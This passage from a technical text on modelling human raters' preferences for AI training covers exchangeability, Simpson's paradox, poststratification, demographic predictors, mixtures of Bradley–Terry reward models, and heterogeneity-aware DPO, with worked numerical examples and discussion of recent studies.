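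A developer with timestamps and rater identifiers can allow for some of this by treating a rater's judgments as exchangeable within a session, and the sessions as exchangeable with one another. In the earlier harm-rating example, the average of four ratings had a variance of 100 and a shrinkage weight of two thirds. Suppose each session also shifts all of a rater's scores up or down by the same amount, and these shifts have a variance of 100. The average of four ratings from one session then has a variance of 200, and the weight on the rater's own average falls to one half. If the four ratings came from four separate sessions, the variance would be 125 and the weight 62%.

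## Using rater characteristics to predict and reweight judgments

The methods described so far use only the raters' judgments. Developers often also know a rater's age, country or politics, and can use these characteristics to predict a particular rater's judgments or to correct for a pool of raters that doesn't match the people the system will serve.

### Which raters a future user resembles

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) describe inference as reasoning from observed cases to a new one. Before using any data, a statistician must judge which observed cases the new one is exchangeable with. For a chatbot developer, the new case is a future user, and the developer must judge which raters that user resembles.

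The 1979 report version of the article shows how much can depend on this. Lindley and Novick imagine 40 patients who received a treatment and 40 who did not. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the others. But among the men, 60% recovered with the treatment and 70% without it, and among the women, 20% recovered with it and 30% without it. The treatment looks good overall because 30 of the 40 treated patients were men, who recovered more often than women whether or not they were treated. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once the data are split into groups.

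The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose 100 raters judge output A and another 100 judge output B, with these numbers approving:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 100 |
| Output B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75 of 100 |

Output A's approval rate is ten points higher than B's in both groups. But when the developer pools the raters, B leads 75% to 45%, because most of B's raters came from the group that approves more readily. If a share $p$ of future users resemble group 1 and the rest resemble group 2, expected approval is $0.4+0.5p$ for A and $0.3+0.5p$ for B, so A is the better choice for any mix of users.

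This reversal can't occur when every rater compares A directly with B, because the pooled result is then a weighted average of the groups' results. But it can occur when different people judge different pairs. Suppose the table shows how often A and B each beat a third answer, C. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit would then give B a reward 1.3 higher than A's, even though A does better against C in both groups.

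But splitting the data is not always right. Lindley and Novick keep the same numbers but replace the patients with plants, the treatment with a white variety, recovery with a high yield, and sex with height. The white variety yields more overall, but less within both the tall and the short groups. A farmer should still plant it, because the variety affects how tall a plant grows, and the farmer has to choose the variety before the plant has grown.

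Similarly, suppose group 1 in the table consists of the raters who said they understood the output. Then only 10 of 100 raters understood A, while 90 of 100 understood B. Future users will presumably have the same trouble with A, so the developer should use the pooled figures and choose B.

Lindley and Novick express the difference in terms of exchangeability. A new patient is exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, whereas a new plant is exchangeable with all past plants of its variety. They avoid the concept of cause because it "does not seem to be well-defined". Later writers have been less reluctant to use it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* covers analyses that use causal diagrams. For developers, both approaches suggest grouping raters by characteristics they had before seeing the output, rather than by their reactions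 to it. Assigning outputs to raters at random also helps because it makes a large imbalance like the one in the table unlikely.

### Characteristics in the prior

Suppose the developer in the harm-rating example finds out which raters belong to the majority, whose true means average 45, and which to the minority, whose true means average 70. The developer can now replace the single overall mean with a regression:

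$$\theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, B_r).$$

Here $x_i$ lists rater $i$'s recorded characteristics, $\beta$ contains the coefficients the developer estimates from the data, and $u_i$ is the part of the rater's mean that the characteristics don't explain. This covariate-conditioned prior treats only the remainders $u_i$ as exchangeable, so the raters themselves are partially exchangeable.

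The estimate for each rater is still a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_i = \omega_i\,\bar y_i + (1-\omega_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{B_r}{B_r+V_i}.$$

Within each group the true means have a variance of 100, so $B_r=100$. With four ratings, $V_i$ is also 100 and the weight is one half. A minority rater whose four ratings average 80 now gets an estimate of $\tfrac12\times80+\tfrac12\times70=75$, compared with 70 under full exchangeability. A majority rater with exactly the same ratings gets 62.5. The gap between them is large when there are few ratings and almost disappears when there are many:

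| Number of ratings, averaging 80 | Group unknown | Minority rater | Majority rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| 1 | 60 | 72 | 52 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

With four ratings per rater and the group means in the prior, the expected squared error is 50 for both groups. Under full exchangeability, it is 58.3 for the majority and 100 for the minority. These are averages, so raters who don't resemble their group can still get less accurate estimates. Some people will also object, on grounds of fairness, not accuracy, to giving two raters with identical answers different estimates because they belong to different groups.

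### Poststratification

The same regression can help when the pool of raters doesn't match the target population. Lindley and Novick describe a similar problem with a medical test. A doctor has test results for 100 patients with and without a disease, and wants to diagnose a new patient from a city where the disease is more common. The doctor can assume that the test reacts to sick and healthy people as it did in the data, but should take the frequency of the disease from the new city. A developer can likewise take each group's judgments from the raters and each group's size from a census.

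This is poststratification. If $P_c$ is the share of the target population in group $c$ and $\hat\theta_c$ is the estimated average judgment of that group, the estimate for the population is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{target}} = \sum_c P_c\,\hat\theta_c.$$

In the harm-rating example, the minority makes up 20% of the raters and the overall mean is 50. If each group makes up half of the target population, the reweighted estimate is $0.5\times45+0.5\times70=57.5$.

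Grouping raters by several characteristics makes the groups small. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations, so a panel of 104 raters would have fewer than three people per combination on average. Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with this by estimating $\hat\theta_c$ from a model that partially pools the groups. The estimate for a combination with only two raters then also draws on ratings from others of the same age, ethnicity or party, and the model can even predict judgments for a combination with no raters.

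Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied the method to chatbots. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and so has some interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and say which was better. In their model, the skill of chatbot $m$ as judged by a participant is

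$$\theta_m + u_{m,\text{age}} + u_{m,\text{ethnicity}} + u_{m,\text{politics}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is shared by everyone and the other terms are adjustments for the participant's groups. They fitted it with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties, and weighted the results to match census data.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 chatbots, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The rest of the ranking varied most with age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups in Britain.

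Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate, so some of this movement must be noise. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked the chatbots differently because they asked about different things, not because they wanted different answers to the same question. This would matter to a developer who wanted to learn about the values of different generations, but not to a company that wants to know how satisfied its users will be, since those users choose their own topics too. The additive formula also assumes that age has the same effect on preferences in every ethnic and political group.

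Poststratification still requires the raters in each group to be exchangeable with the members of that group in the target population. People who sign up for paid online work may differ from others of the same age and politics. In the harm-rating example, if minority raters average 70 but the minority as a whole averages 64, the correct answer is 54.5, and weighting gives an estimate three points too high.

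Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. With 80 majority and 20 minority raters who each give four ratings, the estimate that weights both groups equally has a standard error of 1.8 points. A panel recruited half from each group would have needed only 64 raters to be as precise.

### Copying under-represented judgments

A developer who is training a model needs weighted training data and not just a weighted average. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, propose to copy the judgments of under-represented groups. If group $s$ makes up a share $P_s$ of the population and $S_s$ of the annotators, each of its annotations gets the weight

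$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}.$$

The developer then multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each annotation that many times. Suppose two thirds of annotators belong to type A and one third to type B, but the population is evenly split. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying by $\tfrac43$ turns them into 1 and 2, so every type B annotation appears twice.

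Eckman and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators. They took 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, and computed each tweet's share of "yes" labels from 12 annotations. Simulated type A annotators said "yes" with a probability a fixed amount $\beta$ below this share, and type B annotators with a probability $\beta$ above it. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced dataset had six annotations of each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six of type A and three of type B, and another had nine and three. The adjusted dataset had six of type A and three of type B, plus a copy of each type B annotation.

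They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the original shares. For offensive language, the error grew with $\beta$ when the training data were unbalanced, but with the adjusted data it stayed about as low as with the balanced data. The F1 score, which measures how well the model predicts the yes-or-no label, hardly differed between datasets. This makes sense because with six annotations of type A and three of type B, the average probability is too low by only $\beta/3$, or at most ten percentage points, which changes the label only for tweets near 50%.

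For hate speech, where only 16.7% of labels were "yes", copying did not help on the full set of tweets. For middling values of $\beta$, the balanced data produced the largest errors. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. Suppose 5% of people call a tweet hate speech and $\beta$ is 20 points. Type B annotators then say "yes" 25% of the time, while type A annotators never do, because their rate cannot fall below zero. A balanced panel therefore says "yes" 12.5% of the time, while a panel of nine type A and three type B annotators says "yes" 6.25% of the time, which is closer to the original 5%. When the researchers looked only at tweets with original shares between 40% and 60%, where the type A rate can't hit zero, the adjusted data gave better-calibrated models for both offensive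 language and hate speech.

The simulation shows that the method works when the developer knows everyone's type, the types differ by a constant amount, and the annotators are typical of their type. A developer could apply the same weights to a reward model by multiplying each comparison's term in the training objective by its rater's weight. Reweighting changes how much each group counts but adds no information to the comparisons themselves. In the Pell Grant example, even a perfectly representative panel ranked the aid information too low.

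### How much characteristics predict

How much all these methods help depends on how strongly rater characteristics are related to judgments. In the harm-rating example, group membership accounts for half the variance in raters' true means. Real characteristics usually account for much less.

Homan and colleagues studied 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in three phases. In the first two phases, raters from the United States and India judged the same 990 conversations, and in the third, 104 American raters judged another 350. The researchers compared three kinds of model. The simplest had only an intercept for each rater and one for each conversation. The second kind added race, gender, age, education and phase, and the most complex also let race interact with the other four.

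They scored the models by the log probability that each would assign to new ratings, where a higher number is better. Adding the characteristics raised the score from −56,412 to −47,374, and adding the interactions raised it by another 25. The large improvement may be due to missing data. Forty-four raters had not reported their race, and regression software normally drops incomplete records. Because the score is a sum over all ratings, leaving out 16% of them would raise it by about that much even if the predictions were no better. The share of variance explained by each full model, including the intercepts, rose only from 58.8% to 60.4%.

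Rater characteristics and phase together explained 28% of the variance in the second model. Phase accounted for the largest differences in ratings, and the third phase had more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so the 28% does not measure how much demographics matter.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but the two interacted. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age had a strong effect, although the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient. Some other interactions are based on very few people. Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but there were only ten Indigenous raters and the 95% interval is 0.8 to 15.7.

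Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, asked whether rater characteristics improve predictions once a model already has a person's own judgments. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The study used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Its baseline was a shared language model with a separate final layer for each annotator. The researchers then added a layer for each gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation, one characteristic at a time. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes.

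The group layers made no significant difference. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This result is less surprising given that each annotator had supplied about 17 labels for training. In the harm-rating example, knowing a rater's group improves predictions as much as two more ratings from that rater. This halves the expected squared error for someone who has given no ratings, but reduces the error by only about 10% for someone who has given 17. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be useful as a base rate.

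Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) could predict how they used the rating scale. He checked each against both the slopes and the offsets, making 12 tests. Only gender's effect on the offset survived correction for multiple testing, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance. By the same calculation as before, using Raj's reported variances, knowing a participant's gender is worth less than a tenth of one rating. But the test concerns how generously people score, not which answers they prefer, so it can't show that men and women want the same things from a chatbot.

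### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly agree that characteristics have small effects on average, but several find larger effects for particular kinds of content.

*PluriHarms* (2026), the paper behind the harm ratings that Raj used, tested 13 demographic and psychological traits of raters, ten of which were statistically significant. Raters who had seen more toxic content online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. The dataset's prompts range by design from harmless to very harmful, so most of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which rater traits can't explain. The traits would explain a larger share of the differences between raters.

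The significance tests are less convincing, because the model had an intercept for each prompt but none for each rater. Suppose 100 raters in two equal groups each score 150 prompts, with the variances from the harm-rating example. The gap between the groups then has a standard error of 2.0 points. An analysis that treats the 15,000 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.4, so a gap of one point could appear significant.

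Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found that no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself when their models included intercepts for both annotators and items. This was true for a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness by 262 people and for a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. An earlier analysis of the Reddit data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think this may be because it had no intercepts for annotators. Their own method pushes small and uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so the missing effects could be small rather than absent.

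Two interactions did remain in the Reddit data. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women reacted differently to comments that named people. A model that estimates only whether each group is stricter or more lenient overall would miss both.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a model around one such interaction, between the annotator's racial group and the group that a post targets. The model adds one prediction layer for the annotator's group to another for the target's group. In predicting hate speech judgments by annotators who belonged to the targeted group, it had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text and 0.49 for one that used only the targeted group. When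 software had to guess which group a post targeted, the scores were 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45, respectively.

The comparison with the weakest model suggests that the annotator's group is useful information. But the middle model also had that information, so the new model's lead over it must come from how the new model uses the information. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare their model with one that learns from each annotator's past labels. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out the same gap in some other studies that report gains from demographics. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the characteristics add anything to what a developer with rater identifiers could learn anyway.

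*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) disputes the result of Orlikowski and colleagues more directly. It reports that combinations of characteristics help substantially to explain annotators' labels, even though single characteristics may not. Combinations can capture effects like those Homan and colleagues found for South Asian and East Asian women, but they can also identify individuals. Four characteristics with five values each allow 625 combinations, more than twice the number of annotators in the Reddit dataset, so many combinations would describe a single person. A model could then learn that person's habits without learning anything about a group. Testing the model on people absent from its training data would distinguish the two explanations.

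### Group differences and individual predictions

A characteristic can predict individual verdicts poorly even when groups differ a great deal. In the lynching-tree conversation, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters said "unsafe". Guessing each rater's verdict from the majority view in that rater's group would be right for 32 of the 48 raters, compared with 25 for always guessing "unsafe". Race explains only 11% of the variance in the verdicts, because raters within each group disagreed so much.

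Averaging removes most of this disagreement but leaves the difference between groups. On PRISM, a characteristic that explains 1.8% of the variance in offsets corresponds to a gap of about three points out of 100, if the two groups are equally large. That is small compared with the standard deviation between individuals, which is about 11 points. But with nearly 700 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is less than one point, so the developer can be fairly confident the gap is real.

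Averaging over content also dilutes effects. Suppose Black and White raters differed by 34 points on one conversation in twenty and agreed on all the others. The average gap would be 1.7 points, and an analysis of overall strictness could easily miss it, even though the two groups disagree sharply about the conversations that concern them most.

For a developer deciding whether to poststratify, the relevant number is therefore how far reweighting moves the average, not the share of individual variance explained. With two groups, this shift is the gap between the groups' averages multiplied by the change in one group's share. In the harm-rating example it is $25\times0.3=7.5$ points. If gender shifts PRISM scores by three points and the developer changes the share of women from 50% to 60%, the average moves by 0.3 points, which is hardly worth correcting. Without reweighting, though, recruiting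 more raters from the same source does not reduce the error caused by unrepresentative group shares.

At the other extreme, the expected share of "unsafe" verdicts for the lynching-tree conversation would be 53% if the target population were half Black and half White, but 39% if only one tenth were Black, which would change the majority label. With only 48 raters, the gap between the groups could plausibly be from 7 to 60 points, so a developer would need many more judgments of similar conversations before relying on either figure.

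## Groups inferred from the judgments themselves

Recorded characteristics are usually weak predictors of how a particular person will judge. A developer who has rater identifiers can look for groups in the judgments instead. If some raters keep choosing short answers and others keep choosing long ones, the judgments contain that pattern whether or not it follows age or politics. Statisticians call such groups latent because nobody recorded them.

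### Mixtures of reward models

Suppose the raters fall into $K$ groups. Group $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$ and makes up a share $\omega_k$ of the raters, but nobody knows who belongs to which group. If $D_j$ is the set of comparisons that rater $j$ made, the log-likelihood of a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is

$$\sum_j \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k \prod_{i \in D_j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

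The product covers all of a rater's comparisons because each rater stays in one group. The model still treats raters as exchangeable, since every rater has the same prior probability $\omega_k$ of belonging to group $k$. It differs from the earlier hierarchical models in that the shared distribution $G$ puts all its probability on $K$ points.

The usual way to fit the model is the EM algorithm, which the Dawid–Skene model also uses. The developer starts with a guess at the shares and reward functions and works out the probability that each rater belongs to each group:

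$$\gamma_{jk} = \frac{\omega_k \prod_{i \in D_j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)}{\sum_{l} \omega_l \prod_{i \in D_j} \sigma\big(r_l(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_l(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)}.$$

The new share of group $k$ is the average of $\gamma_{jk}$ over all raters. The new $r_k$ comes from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that weights rater $j$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{jk}$. The developer repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

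In the Pell Grant example, suppose the current estimates put 20% of students in a group that chooses the aid information nine times out of ten and 80% in a group that chooses it one time in ten. A student who chose the aid information in their only comparison has odds of $0.25\times9=2.25$ of belonging to the smaller group, or a probability of 69%. For a student who chose it in three comparisons out of four, the odds are $0.25\times81\approx20$ and the probability is 95%.

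Mixture models assign hidden categories to the raters, rather than to the items as the Dawid–Skene model does. A consistent dissenter can then form a group instead of getting a weight of zero. But EM can settle on different groups from different starting guesses, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

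### Why the same rater has to answer more than once

Imagine two populations judging the same output. In one, every rater approves it half the time. In the other, half the raters always approve it and half never do. If each rater judges it once, the approval rate is 50% in both, and adding more raters won't distinguish the populations. If each rater judges it twice, a rater's two judgments agree 50% of the time in the first population and always in the second.

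Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. Code approval as $+1$ and disapproval as $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance between raters in their average answer to the question. Then

$$\Pr(\text{two raters disagree}) - \Pr(\text{one rater gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the first population both probabilities are 50%, so $\tau=0$. In the second they are 50% and 0%, so $\tau=1$. The repeated questions that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend as a check on reliability can therefore also measure how divided the raters are. The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who picks an answer at random, then remembers and repeats it, will look like someone with a firm opinion.

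Saravanan and colleagues add a third population, in which nobody has an opinion but the interface makes everyone pick a side. This population also produces a 50% split, and repeating the questions gives $\tau=0$, as it does for people who waver. The developer has to let raters abstain to separate people with no opinion from people who waver.

More judgments per rater reveal more about the population, but only up to a point. If raters' approval rates $\theta$ have the distribution $Q$, the probability that a rater approves $k$ times in $m$ judgments is

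$$\binom{m}{k}\int \theta^k(1-\theta)^{m-k}\,dQ(\theta).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of $\theta$ no higher than $m$, so the data depend on $Q$ only through its first $m$ moments, the averages of $\theta,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^m$.

For example, suppose that half the raters in one population approve 20% of the time and the other half approve 80% of the time. In a second population, 18% always approve, 18% never do, and 64% approve half the time. The approval rates in the two populations have the same first three moments (0.5, 0.34 and 0.26), so three judgments per rater are not enough to tell the populations apart. Four are enough, because about 15% of raters in the first population and 24% in the second will approve exactly two times out of four. A developer who had only three judgments per rater and assumed two groups would infer the first population in either case, and the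 model would fit perfectly.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives a method that recovers the distribution with an error of order $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of judgments from each rater. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves that maximum likelihood achieves the same rate, and that no method can do better when there are very many raters and few judgments from each. In that case, reducing the error further requires asking each rater more questions, because recruiting more raters won't improve the rate.

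Comparisons of many different answers carry some extra information, because the Bradley–Terry formula restricts how a group's win rates fit together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, except in rare special cases, this is enough to identify a mixture of two groups, provided the formula is exactly right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, trained mixtures on pairwise comparisons from three or four groups and found that, even though the groups were artificial, the models sorted the data no better than random guessing until they were given longer rankings.

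One of their examples has two equally large groups, one ranking four answers $A,B,C,D$ and the other $B,A,D,C$. Suppose the rankings were $A,B,D,C$ and $B,A,C,D$ instead. Every ranking of two or three of the answers would be as common as before. The two cases differ in whether the people who prefer $A$ to $B$ also prefer $C$ to $D$. Li and colleagues assign each ranking to a group separately, without linking rankings by the same rater, so they need all four answers in one ranking to tell the cases apart. A developer with rater identifiers could instead ask the same people to compare $A$ with $B$ and $C$ with $D$.

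### How finely to divide the raters

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the trade-off between bias and variance when modeling different raters. A single reward model is biased for anyone who differs from the average, while a separate model for each person has high variance because it uses so little data. They propose two compromises, one reward model per cluster of raters or a personal model for everyone built from shared components, and prove bounds on how much data each needs.

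In the earlier example of 100 raters with 20 comparisons each, estimating one rater's reward gap from that rater's own comparisons had a standard error of 0.46. Suppose the true gaps are spread evenly with a standard deviation of 0.5, and someone sorts the raters by their true gaps into groups of equal size. The typical error in a rater's estimated gap is 0.50 with one group, 0.26 with two, and 0.14 with six. With more groups it rises again, reaching 0.46 when every rater is a group of one.

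The gain from grouping depends on sorting raters accurately. If the only evidence is an estimate with an error of 0.46, almost as large as the differences between people, many raters will be put in the wrong group and most of the gain will disappear. Clustering works best when a rater's judgments on many subjects all indicate the same group. With too few groups, people with distinct views end up sharing a model.

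### Blends of basic rewards

People may not come in types at all. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each rater as a blend of $B$ basic reward functions:

$$r_j(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{jb}\, R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{jb}\ge 0, \quad \sum_b w_{jb}=1.$$

A rater who puts all the weight on one function belongs to a cluster, and everyone else falls between clusters. The method fits the basic functions and all raters' weights together by maximum likelihood, averaging the loss within each rater first so that prolific raters don't dominate. For a new rater, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only $B$ weights, whereas a separate reward model would have 4,096 numbers to estimate in a basic version of the method. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate the weights.

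Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with about four comparisons per rater, against 62.5% for one shared reward model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce those results, and learned from the LoRe team that a bug in the data preparation had affected the published numbers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also found that no existing personalised method it tested, including LoRe, beat a single shared model on PRISM. LoRe did better on a set of Reddit summaries with far more judgments per person.

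Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether the personal part of such a model contributes anything. They split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_j=\bar w+\delta_j$, with a penalty on large deviations that works like the shrinkage described earlier. They also allowed negative weights, so one rater can dislike what another likes. Their main data came from Community Alignment, a large five-country collection, and covered 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The model predicted 67% of new comparisons correctly. When they set every $\delta_j$ to zero, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For newcomers with five comparisons each, adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

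The method can find differences between raters. With simulated raters who had opposing tastes, one shared direction was right 52% of the time and personal directions were right 91% of the time. The method also had enough data here, since 225 comparisons are plenty for eight or so weights. Weaker differences could still exist, as could differences that the underlying reward model's description of a text doesn't capture. But before concluding that a method designed to find individual values has found any, a developer should check whether a rater's own weights predict that rater's judgments better than the shared weights do.

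### Weights that depend on the prompt

A person might care about brevity when asking for a recipe and about thoroughness when asking about a medicine. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the mixture's weights vary with the prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big).$$

They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that more data cannot remove, and their lower bound on the loss grows as the groups' preferences move apart. After fitting the mixture of reward functions, they adjust its weights using extra context such as a user's instructions. Each comparison multiplies the weight of reward function $k$ by $e^{-\ell_k/\tau}$, where $\ell_k$ measures how badly that function predicted the choice and $\tau$ here sets how slowly the weights change. They then train a small network to predict the new weights from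 the prompt and the context.

The formula has no index for raters, so its groups need not be groups of people. Two of the training sets, one of them HelpSteer2, combine comparisons made on different qualities, and the mixture may be separating those qualities. Separating them is useful if users can say what they want. But when the weight $\omega_k(x)$ rises for medical prompts, we cannot tell from the model whether different people judged those prompts or the same people applied a different standard. Shen and colleagues also add a term to the loss that favours equal weights, so the fitted weights are a poor guide to how many people hold each view.

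### From types to a single target

Groups can help even a developer who wants one model for everybody. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that users belong to types with different reward functions, and argue that a single model should maximise the average reward across types.

Their reason is that choices reveal only differences in reward. Suppose type 1 values $a$ at 4 and $b$ at 1, while type 2 values them at 0 and 2. The average reward is higher for $a$, but a rule that maximises the lowest reward selects $b$. Adding ten to both of type 2's rewards changes none of its choices. The average is still higher for $a$, but the lowest-reward rule now selects $a$ too. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks the options the same way for every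 set of rewards that fits the choices. They weight each person equally but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

The result assumes that rewards can be compared across types in the Bradley–Terry model's units. That model assigns larger reward differences to types that choose more consistently, so careful people who care little can count for more than careless people who care a lot. A developer could also fix a common zero point for all types, such as the reference model's average reward, which would make the lowest-reward rule well defined. The theorem therefore shows which rules choices alone can support, but not that the average is fair.

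How close a developer can get to the average depends on what information the data include about raters. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, nobody can learn how options rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons. This extends an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

If the data link pairs of comparisons by the same person, the developer can estimate how much people differ. Let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s reward for the first of two answers minus its reward for the second, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average of $\Delta_u$ over people. The share of people who choose the first answer is approximately

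$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u).$$

Standard training leaves out the second term. Adding it corrects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

The approximation works only when the differences between people are modest. In the Pell Grant example with noisy choices, if other content is the first answer, its reward is higher by 1 for 80% of students and lower by 10 for the other 20%. The average difference is −1.2 and the variance is 19.4, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.16, while the true value is 0.585.

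With still richer data, every type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can then learn the best policy exactly by keeping only the unanimous cases. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the odds that a unanimous verdict goes one way rather than the other are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

which depends only on the total reward difference. Suppose the panel for the student example has four members with the majority's rewards and one with the minority's. They all agree about once in 190 comparisons, but when they do, they choose the aid information 403 times as often as other content. The method gets the right answer and throws away more than 99% of the data.

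Direct training does not avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss function guaranteed to find the best policy eventually must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them, as DPO's does. They tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But for each pair of answers they kept drawing labels until all three types agreed, so the better result also used more labels.

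They suggest instead fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the models, and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data and can still be followed by DPO, but it means training and storing several reward models. It also requires knowing the types or recovering them from the judgments, which has the difficulties described above.

### Whom the models predict badly

In a mixture model, it takes more judgments to identify members of small groups. If the group that usually chooses the aid information made up 5% of students instead of 20%, a student who chose it in a single judgment would have a 32% probability of belonging to that group, and the model would still assign that student to the majority. If the student chose it in three out of four judgments, the probability would be 81%.

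Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' judgments on 46 datasets. They found no significant link between how many texts a person had rated and how well the algorithms predicted that person's judgments. Predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would turn a typical error of 25 points into one of about 30.

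The algorithms tested did not include Bradley–Terry mixtures or LoRe, though they did include matrix factorization, which, like LoRe, describes each rater with a short list of numbers. The analysis also gives more weight to raters with more test ratings, so it has the least information about those with the fewest. It compares raters within a dataset, so it does not show whether the algorithms would do worse on a dataset with few ratings per rater than on one with many.

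The link with disagreement has two possible explanations. The algorithms may pull predictions for people with steady but unusual views towards the majority, as shrinkage does. Or some of the raters who disagree most may be answering carelessly, in which case no algorithm could predict them well. Lowmanstone and colleagues read their result as a bias towards people with popular opinions. That may well be right, but their measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of rater, and separating them would again require asking the same people the same questions twice.

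## What happens when the grouping is wrong

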